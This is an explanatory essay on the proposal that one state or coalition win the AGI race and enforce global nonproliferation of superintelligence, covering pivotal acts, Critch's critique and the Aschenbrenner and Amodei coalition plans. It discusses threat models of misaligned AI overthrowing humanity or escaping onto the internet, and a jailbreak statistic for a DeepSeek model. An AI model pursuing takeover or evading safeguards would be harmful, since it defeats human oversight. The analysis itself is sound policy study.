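# Winning the AGI Race in Order to Enforce Global Nonproliferation of Superintelligence

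## What the strategy is and the steps it needs

Winning the AGI race to enforce nonproliferation is a proposed strategy for governing AI in which one state, or a coalition of states, would build the most powerful AI first, then use that power to stop everyone else from building AI that could endanger the world. Its supporters include people who are very afraid of advanced AI. They expect someone to build it whatever they do and doubt that rival governments will agree to abstain, so they conclude that a careful builder should get there first and keep the others out. Almost none of them has written this up as a full plan, so readers have to piece it together from essays by AI executives and researchers, from scenarios, and from critics' accounts of where those essays lead.

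### The basic terms

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Some writers, including Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), compare it with the most competent humans instead. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest it might be as far above us as we are above frogs or fieldmice. Nobody knows when either will arrive. In a 2023 survey they cite, 2,778 experts put a 50% chance on AI outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many people now expect AGI within a decade, and a few think it is already here.

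The strategy depends less on those dates than on how quickly superintelligence follows AGI. Once AI systems can do AI research, each generation can help build the next, and progress could become very fast. Writers call this an intelligence explosion, and it might turn a small head start into an enormous one.

The strategy requires alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. A state cannot enforce nonproliferation with an AI system that does not do what the state wants.

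A lead is the time a rival would need to reach the leader's present capability. Published comparisons usually measure instead how long ago the leader had the rival's present capability. The two figures are equal only if the rival advances as fast as the leader did. A rival six months behind on the published measure would need a year to reach the leader's present level if it advanced at half the leader's past speed, or about a day if it stole the leader's model.

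A decisive strategic advantage is superiority large enough to impose one's will on all other actors, including nuclear powers. It may be military, economic, or both.

The remaining term, "singleton", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world government would be a singleton, whether it was a dictatorship or a democratic republic, and so would a sufficiently powerful machine or a moral code that everyone had reason to enforce on everyone else. Bostrom also imagines a singleton that works almost unnoticed, enforcing a few background conditions and otherwise leaving its inhabitants to their own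 pursuits.

The more modest supporters of the strategy want something close to this last kind, an enforcer that polices AI and lets other countries run their own affairs. But an actor that can reliably stop every rival superintelligence can already block the most serious threat to its own supremacy, so it would be largely free to choose whether to tax other countries and redraw their borders too.

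Bostrom argued that a singleton could end arms races that separate powers cannot end by themselves. But a bad singleton would lack the neighbours that a bad state has today, which can overtake it, take in its emigrants or serve as a model for reform. He also warned that creating a singleton by force, against opponents with significant power, would have its own drawbacks and risks. He thought an agency with a decisive lead in AI could use its technology to keep others from catching up. This is the strategy's central mechanism, but in 2005 Bostrom presented it as a possibility and did not recommend it.

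### The six steps

Every version of the strategy has to get through the following, in roughly this order:

1. The enforcer reaches superintelligence first, or gets so far ahead that no rival can still overtake it.
2. It keeps the superintelligence under control.
3. It turns its lead into decisive power, before the others catch up or attack.
4. It compels or persuades every other actor that could build superintelligence to stop.
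5. It keeps the ban in force, including against actors who were too weak to matter when the ban began.
6. It decides what follows: how long the ban lasts, who shares in the benefits of the enforcer's own AI, and who, if anyone, can overrule the enforcer.

The chance that the whole plan works is the product of six conditional probabilities, p₁ × p₂ × … × p₆, where each is the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier ones did. If every step has a 90% chance, the plan works 53% of the time. At 80% a step, the figure is 26%. Nobody has defensible numbers for these probabilities, and the example shows only how quickly the overall chance falls when a plan has many steps. A supporter can reply that the alternatives also depend on several steps, since governments would have to agree on a treaty, verify it and keep to it, and that a plan with a one-in-four chance may still be the best available.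 The calculation therefore does not refute the strategy, but it does mean that a strong argument for one step, such as that the United States can win the race, is far from enough to justify the whole plan.

The consequences of failure also depend on which step fails. If the enforcer loses the race, a rival gets the position the enforcer wanted. If it wins the race but loses control of its AGI, everyone may lose everything. If the ban breaks down after thirty years, the world is back in a race, perhaps with better knowledge of alignment than it has now.

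The steps also compete for time. Checking whether the system is safe uses up some of the lead, but skipping the checks makes loss of control more likely. A longer lead eases this problem, which is why the size of the lead comes up in nearly every dispute about the strategy.

Versions of the strategy differ most in how they get other projects to stop. In some, an aligned AI carries out a pivotal act, a single action that shuts down all other dangerous projects. In others, a coalition of democracies becomes so strong that its rivals prefer a deal. The coalition may not need total superiority for this, because its rivals only have to believe that they will lose.

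### From decisive advantage to stopping everyone else

The strategy depends most on the belief that the first actor to develop sufficiently advanced AI gains overwhelming power over all others. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., September 2025) sorts expert statements about AI into three doctrines and calls this one the dominance doctrine. According to the extinction doctrine, humanity loses control of superintelligence and then dies out or permanently loses its say over the future. People who hold the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much human work, with serious risks of concentrated power and mass manipulation, but they expect neither extinction nor a weapon that lets one side defeat all the rest.

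The strategy fits most naturally with the dominance doctrine. It makes little sense under the replacement doctrine, on which there is no decisive power to win. Amadori and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning as follows. At some point AI systems do most or all of the work of AI research, and human researchers no longer limit the pace. From then on the gap between the leader and everyone else can only widen. The leader also uses its AI to develop military technology. This could lead to cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, defences that undermine nuclear deterrence, coordinated swarms of drones, and extremely rapid growth in industrial output. Eventually the leader can neutralise any adversary quickly while losing little itself.

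At this point, they write, a decisive advantage "could be used to forcibly stop all other AI programs", by threat or by fighting. That would make the first actor's dominance permanent. A government that believes superintelligence confers overwhelming power has strong reason to fear anyone else building one, and it will never be in a better position to prevent that.

The only source that Amadori and colleagues cite for this step is Bostrom's definition of a singleton, which does not recommend attacking anyone. They attribute a milder strategy to the advocates they name, chiefly Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In that strategy, US-aligned democracies stay ahead and use their position to press others into a nonproliferation regime. Amadori and colleagues add that these advocates regard China as a serious contender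 and believe one must try to win the race, but do not promise victory. The forcible version is thus mostly an inference from the doctrine. The inference is reasonable, but these advocates have not endorsed that version as a policy.

The argument for a ban also has a gap. If the leader's advantage can only grow, a rival's later and weaker superintelligence should not threaten its rule, and a ban looks unnecessary. The case for a ban is much stronger if a lagging project could still do irreparable damage, for instance by losing control of its system or by building a new weapon of mass destruction. The fear of losing control belongs to the extinction doctrine. Amadori and colleagues note that the boundaries between the doctrines are porous and that many experts hedge across them. The strategy seems to combine the extinction and dominance doctrines, since its supporters fear other people's projects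 but are confident about their own.

Supporters of both doctrines expect rapid progress and accept that nobody could control a superintelligence built before someone has solved alignment. They disagree mainly about whether the solution will come in time.

### Three things it is not

Much of what people call the AI race involves no plan to make anyone else stop building superintelligence. A government may want the best AI for growth, prestige or a stronger army, and be content for other countries to have theirs a little later. Wanting to lead for the sake of safety does not amount to this strategy either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes Anthropic's approach as a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company sets an example that others copy. He explicitly says this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

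The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to try to limit China's compute, the hardware and operations that go into training and running AI. In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Chan named these export controls, together with limited capital, as constraints on Chinese AI laboratories. The controls can lengthen a lead, so a state planning to enforce nonproliferation would want them. But a government can impose them without having superintelligence or intending to ban it elsewhere, and it can also drop them. In 2025 the United States moved to loosen its controls, which a state determined to deny superintelligence to its rivals would be unlikely to do. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the Trump administration announced a ban on sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April, reversed itself a few months later, and said in December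 that it would permit sales of the far more powerful H200.

The strategy is hardest to distinguish from a treaty among equals. Both can end in a worldwide prohibition with inspectors and penalties, and if the treaty body were strong enough, both could end in a singleton. They differ in the order of events. In a negotiated halt, the parties stop before anyone has won, and each gives up something it might have had, whereas under the strategy a winner, or a party that everyone expects to win, sets the terms.

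Some proposals combine staying ahead with international coordination. Lifland (2026), speaking for the forecasting group AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, treats staying ahead as a fallback. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. In his view, the United States should resume only if that fails and China seems determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it can without losing, while working to slow China down. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, but he also wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

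### The race in December 2026

The American lead over China is probably around half a year. In October 2026, Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, put it at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that scores models on a common index of capability, has measured a similar lead. Since 2023, every model at the frontier of its index has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The newest model in the index dates from December 2025, so the measurement is about a year old.

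A single release can make the gap look smaller. In July 2026 the Chinese start-up MoonshotAI announced Kimi-K3, by far the largest model with freely downloadable weights at the time. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) reports that Kimi-K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks MoonshotAI published and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Developers choose which benchmarks they publish, so these counts probably make the model look better than it is.

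The American lead may be better measured in compute than in months. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that compute is the real American advantage and estimates that the US has about nine times as much as China. A leading US laboratory has perhaps 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which he estimates makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. Speed grows roughly with the square root of compute because research does not divide neatly among more machines. But he calls the lead illusory if China can copy American models or steal their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and he does not think the laboratories are on track to protect themselves against a state.

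Part of China's position in the AI race already depends on American work. In *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what China can do with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets through smuggled hardware, espionage and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. They want to know how the gap between American and Chinese AI would change if American companies slowed down. An enforcer would need to know this too, because it has to use some of its lead to make its AI safe.

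The leader is also not a single actor. Amodei, quoted in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), says that the American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and he calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a race. To act as enforcer, a government would first have to obtain at least one company's systems and decide what the other companies may do.

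Whether a six-month lead is long enough depends on how much AI progress and safety work can happen in that time. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. If progress doubles in speed, a six-month lead amounts to as much progress as a one-year lead did before, which supports those who think months could be decisive. But safety work may not speed up as much. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is far shorter than that.

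No government appears to have declared the whole strategy as its policy. The closest official statements are about winning the race, but not about forbidding superintelligence to the rest of the world afterwards. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2024 recommendation by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In September 2026 the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei applauds. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

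## Pivotal acts, or using the first aligned AI to stop all others

The starkest version of the strategy needs one actor and one AI system. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has worked on alignment since the early 2000s, argued that the first group to get a controllable AGI would have to use it to stop everyone else from building an uncontrollable one. He called this a pivotal act. Most of the debate about pivotal acts took place before governments paid much attention to AGI, so people usually assumed the actor would be a laboratory.

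### The argument for acting first

The best-known statement of the argument is *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone. Yudkowsky starts by claiming that developers will not get a second try. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but if an AI intelligent enough to kill everyone has the wrong goals, nobody will survive to correct the mistake. He also expects that two years after the leading group can build an AI capable of destroying the world, five others will be able to, because chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods. If the strongest groups all agreed to abstain, weaker ones would still build one later, unless progress in hardware and software stopped worldwide.

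A group that builds a safe AGI and does nothing more with it gains only the time until the next group catches up. In Yudkowsky's recurring example, Facebook's AI laboratory destroys the world six months later. So the first group has to act while few others have AGI. For this, he would accept an AI with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people, because he regards the alternative as near-certain extinction.

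Yudkowsky doesn't derive his figures of two years and five actors, but they look reasonable now that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. His claim about what a misaligned AI would do is more open to dispute. According to a Lawfare review, his later book with MIRI president Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, leaves several questions open, including how hard alignment is and whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. If people could survive and defeat such a system, perhaps with the help of a safe one, the first group would not need to stop its rivals.

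MIRI (2017) had reached a similar conclusion by reasoning backwards from a good future. Humanity would need a long stable period to work out what it wanted. Before that, someone would have to end the "acute risk period", in which AGI might cause a catastrophe at any time. The most likely way to do this was with an AGI that carried out a small set of engineering tasks and had no more ability than those tasks required. A project could build one safely only if it had trustworthy leadership, good security and a lead long enough to spend much of it on safety. MIRI believed no existing project met these conditions.

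Some readers took this for MIRI's own plan. *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* explained that MIRI was describing what it would be least surprised to see if things went well, and was not trying to develop AGI itself.

### What counts as a pivotal act

Yudkowsky wrote up the term in 2015 on the explainer website Arbital. The page, now on the forum LessWrong, defines pivotal acts as actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The definition covers more than stopping rivals. In one example, an AI scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them as software at 10,000 times normal speed, giving each about 27 years of working time per day. The act counts even if other projects continue, because the researchers could do centuries of alignment work before anyone overtook them.

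In another way the definition is very strict. Yudkowsky kept it narrow because he expected people to stretch it to cover whatever research they already wanted to do. He compared AI development to dealing cards from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences, some good (red) and some fatal (black). A card that raised the share of red among the remaining aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal, but one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would not, though it would be very welcome. A joker that kept anyone from ever drawing an ace would matter enormously but would not necessarily be good. A permanent worldwide ban on superintelligence would be such a joker.

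The term "pivotal" originally covered disasters too, so an AI taking over the universe counted as a pivotal event. That made it awkward to ask how hard pivotal acts are, since destroying the world is probably much easier than saving it. In November 2021 an editor, with Yudkowsky's agreement, rewrote the page so that the term covered only good events. The older text also listed, but only as a borderline case, a unified world government with a powerful system for monitoring dangerous technologies, which is close to what supporters of enforced nonproliferation want.

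People mostly use the term for forcibly shutting down all other AGI projects, or even for delaying them. Raemon (2022), in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, objected to this second use. A delay of a few years or decades does not make the world safe unless someone also has a way to use the time. A commenter on that post pointed out that the delay has to last until a second plan succeeds, so six years is enough only if the plan will succeed within six years.

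The usual example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs", the graphics processing units on which developers train and run most advanced AI. Yudkowsky says in *AGI Ruin* that he does not advocate it. Tiny machines would have to find every GPU on Earth without harming anything else, and he thinks an AI that could manage this would be needlessly difficult to align. He uses the example as a slight overestimate of the power an adequate act requires. He also chose it because people would not seriously discuss any adequate act he knew of, and he could truthfully tell anyone shocked by this one that he did not mean it. He has not published the act he considers easiest, so outsiders cannot check whether it would be any easier to carry out or defend.

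### Why a weak act does not seem to be enough

*AGI Ruin* flatly rejects a milder plan that many people have hoped for, in which a developer builds an AI too limited to be dangerous and uses it for one protective task. Yudkowsky's reasoning on this point is probably the most important part of the essay.

An AI can be safe because it is weak, but then it cannot stop other projects. Yudkowsky compares such an AI to a sponge, which is perfectly safe but will not prevent another laboratory from destroying the world. If a weak AI could help someone stop all dangerous projects, people could probably stop them today without it. They cannot, because those who run the projects do not want to stop and are about as capable as those who want to stop them. A successful act must therefore use abilities that humans lack. An AI with such abilities could also kill everyone, so its safety has to come from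 its design. Yudkowsky likens it to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its operators actively maintain the properties that keep it stable.

Training by trial and error does not solve the problem either. Developers can train an AI on millions of harmless attempts at a task, but they cannot let it fail a thousand times at destroying the world's GPUs, because people would notice the attempts. The AI must therefore learn in safe conditions and then behave well in dangerous ones it has never encountered.

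The first group therefore cannot protect the world with an AI weak enough to trust. To use one that is strong enough, it must already have solved most of the alignment problem before its rivals caught up. MIRI kept this reasoning in its own later edition of the essay, though it changed "pivotal act" to "pivotal use" in the main passages.

Yudkowsky's inference that no pivotal act is both safe and sufficient rests partly on the fact that nobody has found one, so it is not a proof. Commenters have suggested acts of intermediate strength, such as persuasive propaganda, or an AI that spends a month finding software flaws and then sabotages competing projects, much as the Stuxnet worm sabotaged Iranian centrifuges. Neither needs machines that roam the Earth. But victims of sabotage repair their software, and an AI that could persuade every government to stop would be dangerous to own. These suggestions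 make the gap between safe and sufficient look narrower, but nobody has shown that any act is both.

### Critch's objection to the intention

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, accepted most of this argument in two posts in 2022 but rejected the conclusion that the first laboratory should attack the others. He agreed that AGI could cause extinction unless developers aligned it very carefully, and that if the world let other projects continue, one of them would probably build an unsafe system. In his view, people who defend pivotal acts look only at the act and forget that an organisation has to spend years intending to carry it out.

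The damage would begin with hiring, because the laboratory would need people who were willing to sabotage other companies, or at least to work beside those who were. They would find it hard to trust outsiders and, as the organisation grew, each other, since any newcomer with ordinary opinions might turn against the plan. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022), the second of the posts, adds that, from the chief executive's point of view, an employee who will break the law for the greater good may one day leave with a copy of the AI and use it against the employer for the sake of a different greater good. If the laboratory did build AGI, everyone would feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors could interfere.

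Employees change jobs and talk, so rival laboratories would learn that this one was prepared to destroy their property. They would fear for their projects, and perhaps for their own safety, and would race harder to get AGI first. *Book Review*, a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, offers some anecdotal support. It suggests that MIRI's warnings about superintelligence helped inspire companies to build it, partly from fear that someone else would build it first and monopolise it.

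Planning a pivotal act would also waste a company's best chance of getting governments to regulate. Critch expected any company close to AGI to develop other startling capabilities first. It could demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger, who could then help bring in regulation. A company that secretly planned to violate property rights and national borders would be badly placed to ask for their help.

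Critch thought humanity should have the means to destroy hardware by force in an emergency, for instance if an AGI escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible country was developing one unsafely. But he objected to AGI developers planning and holding those means. In the second post he distinguished a pivotal act from a pivotal process, in which many institutions bring about the same result piece by piece. His example was an "AI immune system" made up of a far more secure internet and a network of devices whose electromagnetic pulses would disable any equipment that seemed to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one laboratory imposed it on the world, but a process if several states and companies designed and installed the parts, each in its own jurisdiction. Critch thought the process safer and more practical, though he did not predict that it would succeed.

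### The replies

Yudkowsky answered in the comments that the immune system only sounded gentler because Critch had left it vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused to allow monitoring. He said he had talked about burning GPUs to be frank that such things are scary. Another commenter asked what would happen if the network was in the United States and the suspected AI was in China or Russia, or if it was a false alarm. These are good objections to the example, but they weaken Critch's main point less, since it concerns how a laboratory's intentions affect other people before it acts.

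Others doubted that governments would help. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, pointed to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. The risks were easy to understand and people had proposed plenty of rules, but the world had still not banned it. He argued that AI would be harder to ban because the danger is less visible and the profits are much greater. About a year later, he conceded that governments had moved at least slightly towards stopping AI work, and that he deserved to lose some credit for his prediction.

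Wentworth also thought that Critch had made the wrong comparison. He argued that aiming at a pivotal act may well cause all the trouble Critch described and still have a chance of success several orders of magnitude better than getting every major government to cooperate. He offered no calculation for this, and Critch offered no estimate of his own. Some commenters added that laboratories already had so many reasons to race that one more would hardly matter. The writer Scott Alexander proposed a compromise in which nobody should found a company to carry out a pivotal act, but a responsible team that happened to find itself with a suitable AI should use it for one. That would avoid much of the trouble with hiring, but it would not reassure rivals, who would have to guess which teams considered themselves responsible.

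Another objection is that the act's effects would not last. If an AI melted every GPU, the factories would remain and manufacturers would make more. Yudkowsky agreed that even destroying all the chip factories would not be enough, because people would rebuild them within a generation or algorithms would improve until the surviving hardware could run AGI. He would count the act as pivotal only if the machines that melted the GPUs stayed in place and kept anyone from assembling new clusters. Designers would then presumably look for chips that the machines did not recognise, and the machines would need updating.

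So the act has to become permanent enforcement against governments that now regard the enforcer as an enemy. One critic concluded that the team would need an AI able to defeat every army in the world, and would more or less have to become a world government. Supporters replied that propaganda, or machines too hardy to eradicate, might stop rival AI projects without a war. But Yudkowsky himself observed that if an AI could safely find and melt every GPU, having it melt other things, or threatening to, would probably not be much harder, so its owner's power would extend beyond AI.

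### Pressure inside the winning project

Even complete success against outsiders might not give the winner time to think, because of what Cederborg (2024), in *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time*, calls internal time pressure. Cederborg describes a scenario where everything else has gone well. A group of people with artificially enhanced intelligence builds a limited AI that turns them into software, keeps them calm and sane, and permanently removes the threat from all other projects. They now have unlimited time to choose the goals of a much more powerful, autonomous AI that will shape the future. A majority of the group can vote to launch that AI, and can also take the vote away from any members whose enhancement has gone wrong.

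Then the most recently enhanced members, who are also the most capable, realise that the procedure has changed their values. They will lose their votes if the others find out, and the next generation may have different values again if the programme continues. So they have a strong reason to get the powerful AI launched now, using whatever proposal is already popular. They are probably persuasive enough to convince the others, and they can honestly argue that waiting is dangerous.

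The risk is that the popular proposal has a flaw that nobody has noticed. Cederborg argues that making an AI pursue a given goal and seeing what is wrong with that goal are different skills, just as an engineer who can put someone on the Moon may be bad at predicting how the Moon programme will affect society. His example is a proposal for an AI that would act on a negotiated compromise between the wishes of everyone alive. The proposal gave extra influence to people who want to hurt others, and the problem went unnoticed for years.

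Cederborg acknowledges that each added detail makes this story less likely, but he needs only one plausible case because he is arguing against people who assume that the winner will have plenty of time. Another of his cases is much closer to ordinary politics. An electorate controls the limited AI, and launching the powerful one takes two thirds of the votes. A large majority favours one set of goals, but its share is shrinking every year, so it may decide to launch while it still can. Any group that controls the future and expects to lose its majority has the same incentive, even without enhanced minds or secret changes of values.

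### From a laboratory to a state

MIRI itself has moved away from the idea. According to Malo Bourgon's *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), MIRI had until recently placed much more hope in using aligned AI to solve the problem of AGI proliferation than in an international agreement, which looked obviously difficult to reach and enforce. It changed its mind because it had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and because the public and policymakers took the risk of extinction more seriously after the release of ChatGPT than it had expected. MIRI now seeks an international halt to progress towards smarter-than-human AI. By December 2024, MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments acted together to suspend frontier research.

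MIRI still wants a long period without dangerous AI projects, but has changed its mind about who could bring it about. Bourgon thinks that MIRI's policy work is very unlikely to save the world, and that every other plan he knows of is even less likely to. MIRI has not adopted Critch's view, and Bourgon does not say that a pivotal act would be wrong or that intending one would corrupt a laboratory. MIRI also does not want the ban to be permanent, and Bourgon writes that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed superintelligence.

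Supporters of enforced nonproliferation have also changed the actor, from a laboratory to a state or coalition, but that actor must still win the race. This change removes one serious difficulty. Yudkowsky never saw how a private team could realistically get into position to act, because its owners and its government would not knowingly agree. The most likely route he could imagine was an emergency pact between Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and the government of Singapore. A reader replied that larger powers would be tempted to seize the AI from such a small country. The United States would be much less vulnerable to seizure.

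A state could also make do with a less powerful AI. One commenter on Critch's first post described a trade-off between technical and political power: unlimited power of either kind would make the other unnecessary, but any realistic plan needs some of both. A government can already inspect data centres on its own territory, restrict chip sales, bargain with allies and conduct covert operations abroad. In a discussion of a hypothetical, more capable US National Security Agency, one participant thought that such means might limit large AI experiments to a handful of projects worldwide, much as governments have limited nuclear weapons. If so, the AI would not have to do everything itself, and the choice between a weak, safe system and a strong, dangerous one would be less stark.

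Critch's worries about staff also apply less to a state, because armies and intelligence services already employ people who are willing to use force and have laws and chains of command to control them. His worry about rivals applies more. A laboratory that learns of a competitor's plan can work faster or complain to the authorities, but a nuclear power that learns of another state's plan has no authority to complain to and could respond with its own weapons.

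## The case for a democratic coalition that wins and then sets terms

A nuclear power that expected to lose the AI race might go to war before it lost. The best-known advocates of a winning coalition hope to prevent this by offering rivals a deal. Democracies would first build a lead that no rival could expect to close, then promise a share of the benefits to countries that stopped competing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out such a deal in a series of essays in June 2024, and Amodei described a similar one that October in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Both want the democracies to be so strong that refusing would look foolish, though neither proposes attacking a country that refuses.

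### Why democracies would have to win

Aschenbrenner fears a dictatorship that nobody could ever remove. Past dictators depended on soldiers and police, who could refuse orders or stage a coup. A ruler with superintelligence could replace them with obedient robots, have AI systems check every citizen for signs of dissent, and perhaps impose his will abroad. Aschenbrenner admits he does not know what the Chinese Communist Party intends, and that it might leave other countries alone. But given the camps for Uyghurs, the suppression of Hong Kong and the threats against Taiwan, he does not want to rely on that.

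He prefers democracy because he wants a world in which people can keep experimenting and correcting their mistakes. He says he doesn't know what the right values are, so his argument doesn't require democracies to have them. The argument should appeal even to people who have little affection for the US government. It also creates a problem for his side, because if a coalition could stop every rival, nobody outside it could correct its mistakes.

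Amodei starts from a similar worry. He expects AI to improve health almost by default, but sees no comparable reason for it to spread peace or democracy. It can help either side in a conflict, and it looks especially useful for propaganda and surveillance. He concludes that democracies need the upper hand when "powerful AI" (his preferred term for roughly what others call AGI) arrives.

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both think a country that falls behind could be helpless. Aschenbrenner cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. He expects a lead of one to three years on superintelligence to be worth as much, because AI systems would do decades of weapons research in that time. Amodei suggests in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a country three years behind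 could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Neither explains how he arrived at his figure.

Aschenbrenner also wants the lead for the sake of safety, because going fast now might allow the winner to slow down later, when caution is most important. This part of the argument appeals most to people who fear the technology itself. He thinks the developers of superintelligence may have to delay for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, or spend a large part of their compute on alignment. A country two years ahead could do that and still finish first, but he expects a country only two months ahead to keep racing because it has no such margin.

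Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, makes much the same point about companies and regulators. If Chinese laboratories are level with American ones or close behind, companies on both sides will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate. Anthropic adds that Chinese laboratories take less care. As of 2025, only three of the 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluation results. In a US government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic, which cites these figures, competes with the laboratories it criticises. The figures also concern misuse, and are little evidence of whether anyone in either country could control a superintelligence.

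The dominance doctrine does not fully explain why the winner should forbid superintelligence to others. Aschenbrenner's reason is that he expects it to make mass killing easy. North Korea already has a biological weapons programme, and he suspects that it is limited mainly by the ability of its few top scientists. Millions of AI scientists would remove that limit. North Korea could then kill vast numbers of people, even though it could never overtake the United States.

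He thinks a treaty between equals is unlikely to work. If a few months' lead can be decisive, each side could gain enormously from a secret crash programme, and each would fear that the other had started one. The arms control of the 1980s was stable, he argues, because the United States and the Soviet Union both kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. An agreement to have no nuclear weapons at all would be far more fragile, and he thinks an early agreement on superintelligence would be similarly fragile.

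But he does not assume that the United States will win. China had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, so it might build the largest data centres first. In 2024 he thought security at American laboratories was so poor that China could easily steal their methods, and later their models. His first practical demand is therefore to lock down the laboratories.

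### The offer to the losing side

Aschenbrenner would have the United States offer its adversaries a deal once it was clear that it would win the race. America and its allies would promise not to interfere in the affairs of China and other adversaries, and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with them. In return, the adversaries would accept a nonproliferation regime and safety rules. He expects them to agree because they would know they could not win. The offer should also keep them from attacking or sabotaging Western projects in a last attempt to avoid defeat.

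His precedent is the nuclear nonproliferation regime, in which countries received help with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for giving up the bomb. American military power backed the arrangement. He calls this the only path shown to work.

Amodei's guess at the best approach was an "entente strategy", which he named after the title of a paper that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, was about to publish. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build up its AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority (the "stick") and offer a share of AI's benefits (the "carrot") to countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. He compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology.

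The coalition would recruit one country after another until its worst adversaries were isolated and did better by accepting the same deal. They would give up competing, and in return they would receive the benefits and avoid having to "fight a superior foe". The coalition would then not have to defeat its main adversary directly. At best, this would lead to what Amodei calls an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed, for a while, to have no serious competitor. Amodei hopes that democracies could use their lead in AI to make such a position last. He also warns that this would be very difficult and require extraordinarily wise decisions about how to balance incentives and pressure.

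The two bargains differ on noninterference, which would matter a great deal in Beijing. Aschenbrenner promises it, while Amodei hopes that democracies will use their better AI to provide information services that autocracies cannot block, and he imagines giving every dissident an AI adviser on how to bring down a dictator. Amodei's coalition would use the benefits of AI to persuade autocracies to stop competing, and then use AI to defeat their censorship, a combination that *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China* describes as new. A Chinese leader who understood the whole plan would have good reason to refuse the initial offer. Aschenbrenner's offer seems easier for an autocrat to accept, but it would leave hundreds of millions of people under the kind of government Aschenbrenner fears.

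Their goals also differ. Aschenbrenner explicitly wants nonproliferation, while Amodei wants adversaries to stop competing with democracies. That might mean adversaries would be barred from building superintelligence, or only from using it to challenge the coalition. Amodei's comparison with Atoms for Peace suggests the stricter reading, though he never says so.

### How far they go towards force

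Aschenbrenner comes closer to proposing force. He wants the United States to use its lead to enforce safety norms on the rest of the world. He also argues that superintelligence could let its owner destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before they were used, for example by tracking every submarine and sending in swarms of tiny drones. But he describes this to show how much would be at stake, and doesn't recommend it. He treats strikes on data centres as a danger of the race. He recommends making China an offer, and doesn't say what should happen if China turns it down.

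Amodei's phrase about fighting a superior foe could be a threat of war against countries that keep competing, or only a reminder that they would lose any war. Nothing else in the 2024 essay suggests that the coalition would attack first. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that in January 2026 he called for democracies to use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

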